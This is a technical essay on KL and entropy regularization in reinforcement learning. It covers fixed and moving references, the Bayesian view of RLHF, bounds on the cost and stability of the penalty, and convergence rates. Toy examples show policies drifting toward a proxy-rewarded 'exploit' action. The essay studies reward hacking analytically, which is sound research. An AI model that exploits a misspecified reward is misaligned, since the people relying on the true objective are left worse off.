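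Both soft actor-critic papers cite Ziebart for the claim that maximum-entropy policies are robust to model and estimation errors. In the later paper, a real four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, then managed a slope, wooden blocks and steps without more training. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, but they describe no comparison with the same robot trained without it, so the test cannot isolate the bonus's effect. The test also changed the terrain, which affects the transition probabilities, while the reward for walking forward remained correct.

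### Fixed and moving references

KL penalties appear in many other algorithms, but two uses of the same formula lead to different results. In RLHF, the reference is usually a fixed pretrained model. In behaviour-regularized offline learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, the reference is the policy that collected the data. When the reference is fixed in this way, the penalty is part of the problem definition, and the algorithm looks for the optimum of the penalized objective.

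In trust region policy optimization (TRPO), dynamic policy programming (DPP) and maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), the reference is the policy from the previous update. Each new policy must stay close to the last one, but many updates together can produce any policy the starting policy allows. These methods are forms of mirror descent, an optimization method in which each step balances improvement against divergence from the current point.

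The three-action example makes the difference easy to calculate. With the previous policy as reference, each update multiplies the current probabilities by exp(reward/τ) and rescales them. After k updates the policy is

π_k(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(k × reward(a)/τ),

which is exactly the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty weight τ/k. At τ = 4, the true reward after each of the first four updates is 1.44, 1.47, 1.43 and 1.19. After eight updates it is −3.19, and it continues towards −4. A fixed reference with the same τ would have held the true reward at 1.44 indefinitely.

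The boat behaves similarly under TRPO, which evaluates each policy without the penalty. With τ = 1 and an initial policy that circles with probability 0.5, the probability of circling rises to 0.59 after one update and 0.95 after five, and approaches 1 with further updates. If that initial policy is kept as a fixed reference, the probability stays at 0.60.

When a moving-reference method converges, successive policies are the same, so the divergence penalty is zero and does not affect the solution. Geist and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the average gap between these policies and the unregularized optimum shrinks to zero. Their theorem covers idealized versions of the methods. In practice, TRPO constrains the divergence instead of penalizing it, and its networks and samples introduce errors.

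| Method | Regularizer | Reference | What the exact method converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly solvable control | KL on next-state probabilities | Passive dynamics, fixed | Penalized optimum |
| G-learning, constant τ | KL | Chosen policy, fixed | Penalized optimum |
| G-learning, τ falling to 0 | KL | Chosen policy, fixed | Moves towards the unregularized optimum |
| Soft Q-learning | Negative entropy | Uniform, fixed | Penalized optimum |
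| Soft actor-critic | Negative entropy | Uniform, fixed | Best penalized policy the actor can represent |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | KL | Pretrained model, fixed | Reference tilted by the learned reward |
| Behaviour-regularized offline learning | Often KL | Data-collecting policy, fixed | Penalized optimum |
| TRPO, DPP, MPO | KL | Previous policy | Unregularized optimum |

An algorithm can use both penalties at once. In a one-state problem, give the penalty towards the fixed reference weight τ and the penalty towards the previous policy weight σ. Each update then gives

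log π_new = (τ log π0 + σ log π_old + reward)/(τ + σ) + constant.

Setting the old and new policies equal cancels σ and leaves the usual exponentially tilted policy, π ∝ π0 exp(reward/τ). The weight σ controls only how quickly the policy reaches it.

Therefore, only a penalty that persists at the optimum can change which policy a fully trained system ends up with. This requirement is necessary but not sufficient, since the softmax policies in the previous section met it and still earned a true reward of −3.00 at τ = 2. However, with a moving reference, as with a fixed one, the starting policy can exclude an exploit entirely by giving it zero probability. Stopping early also keeps the policy near its start, and in the one-state case it gives exactly the policy that a fixed penalty would, but this protection depends on when training stops. Resetting a fixed reference to the current model weakens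 its protection. At τ = 2, one reset followed by further training gives the τ = 1 policy and lowers the true reward from 1.47 to 1.19.

### The optimal policy as a posterior

The tilted reference has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) is the standard account of this view, known as control as inference. Korbak and colleagues apply it to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They imagine observing that an answer x is optimal, an event O with a likelihood proportional to exp(reward(x)/τ). If the pretrained model π0 is the prior, the posterior is

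p(x|O) ∝ π0(x) exp(reward(x)/τ),

which is the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

The objective also has a Bayesian meaning. Dividing the KL identity by τ gives

E[reward/τ] − KL(π‖π0) = log Z − KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the penalized objective, up to a scale factor. Statisticians call it a variational lower bound because it never exceeds log Z, the logarithm of the total probability of the evidence, up to a constant. Maximizing the bound brings π as close as possible to the posterior π*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) stresses that the penalty measures divergence from the prior, while training reduces divergence from the posterior.

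The Bayesian view explains why the objective contains a KL term. Without it, the target would be a single best answer instead of an updated distribution over answers. In this view, τ sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. With a weak penalty, the reward counts almost as absolute truth, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes it, while a strong penalty permits only a modest update. The paper cautions that the equivalence applies to the limit of training and only suggests what happens in practice.

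The Bayesian reading assumes that the proxy reward is a valid log-likelihood and makes no allowance for errors in it, so the update is only as reliable as the proxy. In the three-action example at τ = 1, exploit's 5-point lead over plain becomes a likelihood ratio of 148 to 1, and the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that exploit's score of 6 is wrong.

Adding doubt about the reward lowers the posterior probability of exploit by less than its expected reward would suggest. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that exploit's reward is −4 and a 10 percent chance that it is 6, so its expected reward is −3. Averaging the likelihood over the two cases at τ = 1 gives 0.1e⁶ + 0.9e⁻⁴ ≈ 40, still 15 times the likelihood for plain. The posterior probability of exploit falls from 0.081 to 0.009, which is still nine times its prior. Using the expected reward in the exponent instead would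 give a probability of about 0.00001. The results differ because the exponential gives the optimistic case most of the weight, so how uncertainty enters the calculation matters as much as how large it is.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticizes Levine's framework for the more general setting where the learner does not know the system it controls. It reinterprets K-learning, which O'Donoghue published in 2018, as a modification of that framework with principled statistical inference. Even a sound treatment of unknown dynamics would leave the likelihood unchanged when the reward is misspecified.

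### Average reward and conditional entropy

Neu and colleagues arrive at the same family of policies by optimizing over state–action frequencies. For the average-reward problems that are their main setting, the regularized Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = τ log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp((r(s, a) − ρ + E[v(s′)])/τ),

where ρ is the best penalized average reward. Subtracting ρ at every step keeps v finite in place of discounting. They write the penalty weight as 1/η and treat η as a learning rate.

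Their regularizer is the negative conditional entropy of the joint distribution μ(s, a), which gives the long-run frequency of each state and action:

R(μ) = Σ μ(s, a) log(μ(s, a)/μ(s)).

Here μ(s) is the frequency of the state, so the ratio is the policy π(a|s). The formula averages the negative entropy of the policy's action choices over the states it visits. The joint entropy would also reward spreading visits across states. Under the discounted occupancy measures introduced earlier, the boat that finishes at once has weight 0.1 on finishing and 0.9 on the time after the race, so its joint entropy is 0.325. Its conditional entropy is 0 because it never randomizes.

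Neu and colleagues prove that R is convex in μ. Since expected reward is linear in μ, the whole problem is a convex optimization problem. Its dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, yields the regularized Bellman equation. Ziebart had noted a similar duality for tasks that end after a known number of steps. Neu and colleagues' result also holds for discounted problems, with occupancy measures in place of long-run frequencies.

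This view lets Neu and colleagues identify which methods optimize a consistent objective. They show that exact TRPO is identical to an earlier algorithm with a known guarantee, so it converges to the optimal policy. Its inventors had claimed only that no update would make the policy worse. Neu and colleagues also argue that A3C, a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus, may never converge. A3C weights the bonus by the states that the previous policy visited, so its objective changes at every update.

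Neu and colleagues also compared the methods on a grid with prizes of 5, 50 and 200, where moves failed a tenth of the time and the algorithms had to learn the dynamics. Each method ran for 500 rounds of 500 samples, repeated 20 times for each penalty weight. At intermediate weights, most methods sometimes found the route to the largest prize. Regularized value iteration with a fixed weight and a fixed uniform reference never learned the optimal policy, and they call that combination a bad choice. This judgment assumes the rewards are correct. If the prize of 200 were a reward error, failing to reach it could be better.

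## The cost in reward and the gain in stability

If the reward is correct, a penalty usually lowers the return below the ordinary optimum and can never raise it above that. In exchange, the penalty may give some protection against a wrong reward. The loss can be negligible or severe, depending on the penalty weight, the horizon and how precisely the policy must act to do the task.

### An upper bound on the cost

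Suppose the penalty τΩ always lies between two numbers L and U. Geist and colleagues prove that in every state the optimal penalized policy loses at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) of ordinary value compared with the best policy. The proof takes three lines. Over the discounted future, any policy accumulates penalties that add up to between L/(1 − γ) and U/(1 − γ). Write π_τ for the penalized optimum and π* for an ordinary optimal policy. Then

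value of π_τ ≥ penalized value of π_τ + L/(1 − γ)

≥ penalized value of π* + L/(1 − γ)

≥ value of π* − U/(1 − γ) + L/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps use the bounds on the accumulated penalty, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher penalized value than π_τ.

With an entropy bonus, Ω lies between −log|A| and 0, where |A| is the number of actions, so the loss is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). For 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 × 1.386/0.01 ≈ 13.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value is at most 100, so the loss is at most about 14 percent of the maximum.

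With a KL penalty, Ω lies between 0 and log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability the reference policy gives any action, so log(1/p) replaces log|A| in the bound. In the three-action example, this is log 1000 ≈ 6.91, compared with log 3 ≈ 1.10 for an entropy bonus. If the reference policy never takes some action, the bound is infinite, which is correct because that action might be the only good one.

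Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a sharper bound on the loss for the KL penalty. The last step of the proof needs only the penalty that π* incurs, not the largest possible penalty. The loss is at most τ/(1 − γ) times the average divergence of π* from the reference over the states that π* visits. In the three-action example, the best action under the true reward is "good", which the reference takes with probability 0.399, so the bound falls from 6.91τ to 0.92τ. At τ = 1 the actual loss is 0.36.

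### Why the cost can be far below the bound

Both bounds shrink in proportion to τ, but the actual loss often shrinks much faster. In a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the penalized policy takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), so it loses about 0.00005 in expected reward. The bound is 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.069, more than a thousand times the actual loss.

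The bound is loose because it includes π*'s penalty but not π_τ's. When τ is small, the two policies are almost identical, and so are their penalties. Subtracting π_τ's penalty from π*'s gives a bound of 0.1 × (0.6931 − 0.6926) ≈ 0.00005, which is close to the true loss.

Müller and Cayci prove that this happens in every finite discounted MDP. Let g be the smallest amount by which the q value of a suboptimal action falls short of the best q value in its state. For τ up to 1, the loss is at most a constant times

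τ^(−c) e^(−g/τ),

where c is the average divergence of π* from the reference, divided by 1 − γ. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor and a different power of τ, so no general bound can have a better exponent. If several policies are optimal, π* is the one closest to the reference, and the penalized policies converge to it as τ falls to zero.

Their proof follows the penalized optimum as t = 1/τ increases. They show that each action's probability changes at the rate

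dπ_t(a|s)/dt = π_t(a|s) × (q(s, a) − v(s)),

where q and v are the ordinary values of the current policy π_t. In a one-state problem, this comes from differentiating the exponential tilt. The linear bound implies that q − v approaches its final value with an error of order 1/t. A suboptimal action with gap g therefore loses probability at a relative rate close to g, which produces the factor e^(−g/τ). The errors of order 1/t add up to a multiple of log t, which produces the power of τ.

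The three-action example shows when the exponential takes over. Suppose for the moment that the proxy is correct and exploit really is worth 6:

| Penalty weight τ | Loss against always choosing exploit | Linear bound, τ log 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.43 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0002 | 1.7 |

As τ decreases, the loss stays near 4 until the tilt outweighs the reference's 399-to-1 odds in favor of good over exploit, at τ = 4/log 399 ≈ 0.67. Below this value, the loss falls sharply.

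With a long horizon, the exponential guarantee may take effect only at very small τ. In the earlier case with 4 actions and γ = 0.99, c is 1.386/0.01 ≈ 139 if every state has a single best action. If g = 1, the factor τ^(−c) e^(−g/τ) is more than 10^134 at τ = 0.1 and drops below 1 only when τ is about 0.001. The actual loss may already be small at much larger τ, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Also, as Müller and Cayci point out, g normally can't be known without first solving the problem.

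The exponential rate also depends on the regularizer. Müller and Cayci study a family of penalties that grow more steeply than negative entropy near zero probability, and for these the loss shrinks only as a power of τ. For the log barrier, −Σₐ log π(a|s), which belongs to this family, the loss is proportional to τ. In the two-action problem at τ = 0.1, the policy under the log barrier chooses the worse action 9 percent of the time, so the loss is 0.09. Under the sparsemax penalty, the policy never chooses the worse action and loses nothing. When the reward is correct, a penalty therefore loses less reward if it lets the policy easily reduce the probability of poor actions.

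### Tasks that need precise actions

With continuous actions there is usually no smallest gap, because some actions are almost as good as the best one. Suppose the reward for choosing a number a is −a², and the policy earns an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ/2, so it loses τ/2 in expected reward for every τ > 0. The bound by log|A| does not apply either, because the entropy of a probability density falls without limit as the density narrows. For a model with continuous actions, *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) instead bounds the difference between the smoothed and ordinary maximum by a multiple of τ(1 + |log τ|). In the example with −a², this difference is (τ/2)|log(πτ)|, where π ≈ 3.14, so the logarithm appears in the actual difference as well as in the bound.

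The loss can be much larger over several steps. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) constructed a small example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state the agent picks again and earns 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero, but −20 otherwise. In the bad state every number earns −1. With γ = 0.99, the best return is 0.99 through the good state and −0.99 through the bad one.

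An entropy bonus with τ = 1 reverses this ranking. To earn the 1 point, the agent must stay within an interval of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. In the bad state it can spread its choices over the full width of 2, for an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. With the entropy bonus added, the good state is worth about −0.61 and the bad one about −0.31, so the exact softmax policy enters the bad state 57 percent of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse because its policy has a single peak, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, found the correct half.

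Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar trap can be added to any MDP with continuous actions. They insert extra states with suitable rewards and action ranges, which make the entropy-regularized optimum as bad as the worst policy in the original problem but leave the best ordinary return unchanged. The bound of Geist and colleagues still holds, but the construction can make the action ranges as wide or narrow as needed, so no fixed U and L apply. The theorem concerns exact optima, so longer training or better exploration would not help.

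They then compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping, all tasks where exploration mattered more. It could learn to fly the quadrotor under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones, where PPO succeeded.

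The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so the comparison alone cannot show what caused the failures. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra critic on the same data without the entropy term, and used its q values whenever the two critics disagreed strongly. This change corrected most of soft actor-critic's mistakes in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Automatic tuning of τ helped on some of the hard tasks, but soft actor-critic still did not outperform PPO. The tuning sets one τ for all states, while these tasks require precision in a few critical states and tolerate randomness elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues present the two-critic version as a diagnosis rather than a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across the action space becomes infeasible with many action dimensions.

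### How far the policy moves when the reward changes

What the penalty gives in return is stability. Suppose two rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action. The limit of ε/(1 − γ) on the change in optimal values, which holds without a penalty, also holds with one, because the smoothed maximum, like the ordinary maximum, cannot change by more than the largest change in its inputs. Under a KL penalty,

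log π*(a|s) = log π0(a|s) + (q(s, a) − v*(s))/τ.

Both q and v* can move by ε/(1 − γ), in opposite directions at worst, so the log-probability of any action changes by at most

2ε/(τ(1 − γ)).

The penalty weight enters only in the last step, the softmax. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) reports the same for games with a very large population of players, where the limit on the change in q does not depend on the temperature. The paper's bound for the softmax step also limits how much probability can move between actions. In an ordinary discounted MDP, that limit is ε/(2τ(1 − γ)).

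With a fair coin as the reference and τ = 1, raising the boat's prize from 9.99 to 10.01 lowers the probability of circling only from 0.5005 to 0.4995, whereas the same change reversed the unpenalized policy. Xu proves a similar continuity result for the entropy bonus.

Long horizons weaken this guarantee too. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and an error of ε = 0.05, it allows the log-probabilities to change by up to 100, which is no restriction in practice. Lowering that bound to 1 would require τ = 10. With 4 actions, the bound on the cost would then be 1,386, although the largest possible value is 100. The product of the stability and cost bounds is 2ε log|A|/(1 − γ)², which doesn't depend on τ, so changing τ to reduce one bound raises the other by the same factor.

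Whether a policy is stable enough also depends on how much harm an action can do. In the three-action example, the reward error is 10 for exploit and 0 for the others. Subtracting 5 from every proxy reward leaves the policy unchanged and brings all errors within ε = 5. At τ = 2, with no future to discount, the log-probability of exploit can then change by at most 5, so its probability can change by at most a factor of 148. The optimal policy gives exploit a probability of 0.000065 under the true reward and 0.0096 under the proxy, a factor of 147. The error moves the policy almost as far as the theorem allows, and the result is tolerable only because exploit was so rare under the true reward.

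### A reward that is wrong by a bounded amount

Now let the proxy differ from the true reward by at most ε everywhere, and let C be the bound on the cost of the penalty, (U − L)/(1 − γ). No policy's true value differs from its proxy value by more than ε/(1 − γ). For the policy π_τ that is optimal under the penalized proxy,

true value of π_τ ≥ proxy value of π_τ − ε/(1 − γ)

≥ best proxy value − C − ε/(1 − γ)

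≥ best true value − C − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The loss is thus at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + C. Without a penalty, C is zero. With 4 actions, γ = 0.99, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 10 without the entropy bonus and 23.9 with it.

A larger upper bound does not prove a larger loss, but here we can find the worst case exactly. If we know only that each error is at most ε, the proxy might overrate every state-action pair by ε. A policy's worst possible true return is therefore its proxy return minus ε/(1 − γ). The subtracted amount is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes the proxy without a penalty has the best guaranteed return.

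Randomness can still help if the aim is to limit regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the true reward. Suppose the proxy rates two actions equally and each rating could be off by up to 1. Always choosing the same action can lead to a regret of 2, while tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1. But randomizing helps only among actions whose proxy rewards are close, and it helps less as the number of such actions grows. With ten tied actions, choosing uniformly can still lead to an average regret of 1.8.

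Beyond this limited hedge, whether a penalty makes up for the reward it gives up depends on where the errors lie. In the three-action example at τ = 2, moving the error of 10 from exploit to good while keeping the proxy fixed makes the true rewards 1 for plain, −8 for good and 6 for exploit. The policies don't change because the proxy doesn't, and the maximum error is still 10. The penalty raises the true reward from −4 to 1.47 when the error is on exploit, but lowers it from 6 to −3.61 when the error is on good. The reward falls in the second case because the penalty holds the policy close to a reference that chooses good 40 percent of the time.

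## Convergence rates and the build-up of errors

The bounds so far describe the exact optimum of a penalized objective. An algorithm approaches that optimum step by step, usually with estimates of q that contain errors. A penalty can speed up convergence and average out some of these errors. But the guarantees measure progress towards the optimum for whatever reward the algorithm optimizes, so faster convergence does not correct an error in that reward.

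### Value iteration and policy iteration

The simplest method is regularized value iteration, which repeatedly applies the optimality operator T*. Each round multiplies the distance to v* by at most γ. The error shrinks a hundredfold in 44 rounds when γ = 0.9 and in about 460 rounds when γ = 0.99. Ordinary value iteration has the same guarantee, so the penalty does not change the worst-case speed.

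Value iteration can converge faster on particular problems. For the boat with τ = 1 and a fair coin as reference, starting from a guess of 0 leaves errors of 0.91, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.10 after the first four rounds. An error in the value of being on the course carries over to the next round only if the boat circles. Near the optimum, the boat circles with probability 0.60, so each round multiplies the error by 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always circles, so the factor is 0.9.

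Geist and colleagues analyse a more general method, regularized modified policy iteration. Each round finds the greedy policy for the current guess v, then applies that policy's evaluation operator T_π to the guess m times. With m = 1 this is value iteration. As m grows without limit, it becomes policy iteration, where each round evaluates its policy completely. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but each one takes more computation. If the boat starts with the fair coin, its value is 0.035 below the penalized optimum. One round of policy iteration cuts this gap to 0.0003, while value iteration would need about eight rounds to do the same.

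### How errors accumulate

With neural networks and sampled data, neither half of a round is exact. Geist and colleagues allow an evaluation error in each new guess and a greedy error in each new policy, then bound the loss in penalized value after many rounds. If the evaluation errors never exceed ε and the greedy errors never exceed ε′, their theorem implies that the loss eventually falls to at most

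(2γε + ε′)/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the bound. An error made i rounds ago is scaled by γⁱ, so roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) rounds contribute. The resulting policy then acts on mistaken values at every future step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100, and an evaluation error of 0.001 per round allows a loss of up to 19.8.

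A second version of the theorem uses average errors instead of the largest ones. It multiplies them by concentrability coefficients, which are large when the policies visit states that are rare in the distribution used to measure the errors.

Both versions match the known bounds for unregularized MDPs, "no better nor worse" in Geist and colleagues' words. They say this justifies studying regularized MDPs, but admit that it doesn't explain why regularized algorithms work so well in practice. They suggest that more random policies might have smaller concentrability coefficients and that a penalty might make the greedy step easier to approximate, but leave both ideas for later work.

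The theorem also adds up the absolute sizes of the errors, so an overestimate of a value by 1 in one round and an underestimate by 1 in the next do not cancel.

### Why entropy speeds up policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the tabular softmax version, each state-action pair has its own parameter θ(s, a), and the policy is the softmax of these parameters. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. Convergence is called linear if each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor below 1, as in value iteration, and sublinear if the error shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/t after t steps.

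Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the error shrinks like 1/t without an entropy bonus, where t is the number of iterations, and exponentially with one. They also prove that the method without the bonus cannot in general converge faster than 1/t. These results assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each state and action.

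Gradient ascent converges faster with the entropy bonus because the gradient shrinks more slowly as the objective nears its optimum. Under continuous gradient ascent, the gap between the current and optimal objective values falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Without regularization, that length may be only a constant c times the gap, in which case the gap falls at a rate of c² × gap² and decays like 1/t. With the entropy bonus, the length is at least c times the square root of the gap, so the gap falls at a rate of at least c² × gap and decays at least exponentially fast.

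The constants matter as much as the form of the curve. An example is a single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, where time is the sum of the learning rates. Without regularization, the probability of the worse action eventually behaves like 1/(2t), so it takes about 50 units of time to reach 1 percent. With an entropy bonus of τ = 0.5, the error in the log-odds near the optimum shrinks a hundredfold in 44 units. With τ = 0.1, the same reduction takes about 500,000 units. Convergence is still linear, but it is slow because a parameter's gradient is proportional to the probability of its action, and the regularized optimum gives the worse action a probability of only 0.00005.

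A low probability causes even more trouble when the rare action is the best one. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the unpenalized softmax method can take exponential time or longer just to reduce the gap to a constant, and suggests that progress stalls when the optimal action has a probability close to zero.

### Natural gradients and mirror descent

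Natural policy gradient removes this dependence by rescaling the gradient. For a tabular softmax policy, the rescaling cancels the action's probability, so each parameter changes in proportion to how much better its action is than the policy's average. At the reference policy in the three-action example, with a learning rate of 1, an ordinary gradient step on the proxy raises the parameter for the good action by 0.24 and the parameter for the exploit action by 0.005. A natural gradient step raises them by 0.6 and 4.6. The ordinary gradient changes the exploit parameter very little at first because the policy almost never takes that action. This delay gives some accidental protection, which natural policy gradient lacks even though it is the better method.

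*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves linear convergence to the penalized optimum for tabular softmax policies with exact evaluation. Once the policy is close enough to that optimum, convergence becomes quadratic, meaning the error after each iteration is proportional to the square of the error before it. The method also remains stable when evaluation is inexact.

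Policy mirror descent extends this to other penalties. At each state, the new policy maximizes

Σₐ p(a) q(s, a) − τ Ω(p) − (1/η) D(p, π_old),

where η is the learning rate and D measures departure from the previous policy. When Ω is negative entropy, D is the KL divergence. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose D to fit the regularizer and prove linear convergence for any convex Ω, even one with kinks or flat stretches. Their examples include a penalty that rules out forbidden actions and one that charges different costs for different actions. The number of rounds needed for accuracy ε is on the order of

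(1 + ητ)/(ητ(1 − γ)) × log(1/ε).

For γ = 0.99 and a hundredfold reduction, this expression is about 5,070 when ητ = 0.1, 920 when ητ = 1, and 460 as η goes to infinity, where the method becomes regularized policy iteration. The theorem assumes exact evaluation and exact policy updates. If either is inexact, the method converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor.

Exact evaluation takes a lot of computation, and practical algorithms such as soft actor-critic improve their estimates only a little before changing the policy again. In *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that mirror descent still converges linearly if q receives just one exact Bellman update per round, for any positive constant learning rate and any finite starting estimate. TD stands for temporal difference, the method of updating a value estimate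 from the reward and the estimated value one step later.

They also cover learning from a single stream of experience that another policy generates. To get within ε of the optimum on average, the method needs a number of transitions on the order of

1/((1 − γ)⁵ σ ε),

ignoring logarithms, where σ is the smallest long-run frequency of any state–action pair in that stream. This result requires a strongly convex regularizer. For γ = 0.99, σ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the expression is 10¹², so the result shows how the requirement scales without giving a practical budget.

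| Method | Penalty | Error after t rounds, up to constants | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Any strongly convex, or none | γᵗ | Exact updates |
| Softmax policy gradient (Mei and colleagues) | None | 1/t | Exact gradient, tabular |
| Softmax policy gradient (Mei and colleagues) | Entropy | e^(−ct) | Exact gradient, tabular |
| Policy mirror descent (Zhan and colleagues) | General convex | (1 − (1 − γ)ητ/(1 + ητ))ᵗ | Exact evaluation, tabular |
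| One-step mirror descent (Chen, Li and colleagues) | General convex | (1 − min(1 − γ, ητ/(1 + ητ)))ᵗ | One exact update of every q value per round, tabular |

Results beyond the tabular case need stronger assumptions. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a linear rate only up to an error that depends on how well the chosen features represent the problem. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) allows continuous states and actions, but assumes that the features can represent the policies' penalized q values exactly, up to a shift in each state. Its result is for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Neither paper's result covers large neural networks trained on samples.

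A linear rate to the penalized optimum also does not mean equally fast convergence to the ordinary one, because a fixed τ leaves an error from the penalty. If k is the number of rounds and g is again the smallest gap between the best and a suboptimal action, natural policy gradient has an optimization error of about e^(−τηk) and a penalty error of about e^(−g/τ). Müller and Cayci balance the two by choosing τ based on the number of rounds, which makes the total error fall roughly like e^(−√(gηk)). They also show that the unpenalized method eventually converges faster, like e^(−gηk). These rates omit powers of k and τ that can dominate for a long time.

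In the three-action example, fast convergence and good behaviour come apart. Set τ = η = 1 and run mirror descent on the proxy with a KL penalty towards π0. Each update halves the remaining error in the log-odds:

| Updates | Gap to the best penalized proxy value | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 1.28 |
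| Limit | 0 | 1.19 |

The gap closes quickly, as the theory predicts. After the first update, every improvement in the penalized proxy value lowers the true reward.

### Averaging random errors

The bound of Geist and colleagues does not let errors cancel. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, show that they can cancel under a KL penalty towards the previous policy, the moving reference described earlier. If σ now denotes the weight of that penalty, k updates give

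π_k ∝ π0 exp((q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/σ).

The sum of the k q estimates so far is k times their average, so the policy is a softmax of that average with temperature σ/k. If each estimate contains an independent error with mean zero, the typical error in the average shrinks like 1/√k. Ordinary value iteration takes its policy from the latest estimate alone, so it doesn't average out these errors.

Vieillard and colleagues' (NeurIPS 2020) performance bound depends on the size of the average error and grows linearly with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) instead of quadratically. For γ = 0.99, the horizon factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers noted that the method converges when the errors are independent and centred on zero, which standard approximate dynamic programming does not guarantee.

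Deep reinforcement learning often violates the independence assumption. The network usually starts each round from its previous weights, and successive rounds reuse much of the same data, so errors tend to be similar from one round to the next. *StaQ* (2025) describes a test on Pendulum and MountainCar, two small control tasks whose exact q values can be computed. As training went on, a weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest single error. Correlation therefore did not eliminate the benefit of averaging in these tasks, though they are far simpler than most uses of deep reinforcement learning.

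Errors from a misspecified reward do not cancel across rounds. Running an algorithm on the proxy is equivalent to running it on the true reward and adding the same Δ to every q estimate in every round, so the average error over k rounds is Δ for any k.

To compare the two kinds of error, we can add independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 3 to each round's rating of each action in the three-action example. A single round then ranks plain above good 41 percent of the time, although good is better by 1. The average of 100 rounds does so less than 1 percent of the time. But a single round ranks exploit above good 83 percent of the time, and the average of 100 rounds does so almost always. Averaging removes the noise that sometimes kept the learner from ranking the overrated action above good.

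With a fixed reference added, averaging still reduces independent noise but not a constant error. If the fixed penalty has weight τ and the moving one has weight σ, the policy depends on a weighted average of past ratings, in which each round's weight is σ/(σ + τ) times that of the next. For τ = 1 and σ = 9, averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 23 percent of its original value. The weights sum to 1, so an error of 10 in every round stays at 10. The fixed reference still limits how far the policy follows that error.

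The better dependence on the horizon doesn't protect against a wrong reward. If every round contains the same error of size ε, the bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Optimizing a wrong reward exactly, without a penalty, gives a bound of the same form, with a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Averaging can stop the algorithm from magnifying the reward error, but it can't reduce the loss that the error already causes at the optimum.

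*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast across the steps of a single task. The typical total of the one-step errors grows like the square root of the number of steps when the errors have mean zero and are only weakly correlated, but in proportion to the number of steps when they all have the same sign. Over 100 steps with errors of size 0.1, the totals are about 1 and 10. If all rewards are negative, for example, a value estimate that shrinks towards zero is too optimistic at every step, so its errors all have the same sign.

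### Learning with fewer samples

A penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed to learn a good policy. By the KL identity, a policy π loses τ KL(π‖π*) in a single state. If π is optimal for slightly wrong q values, this loss is approximately the variance of the q error across actions, divided by 2τ. If two actions are equally good, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, overrating one action by 0.2 causes a loss of 0.005. Halving that error to 0.1 quarters the loss to 0.00125. Without a penalty, even a tiny error can switch the policy entirely to the wrong action, so the loss can be as large as the error.

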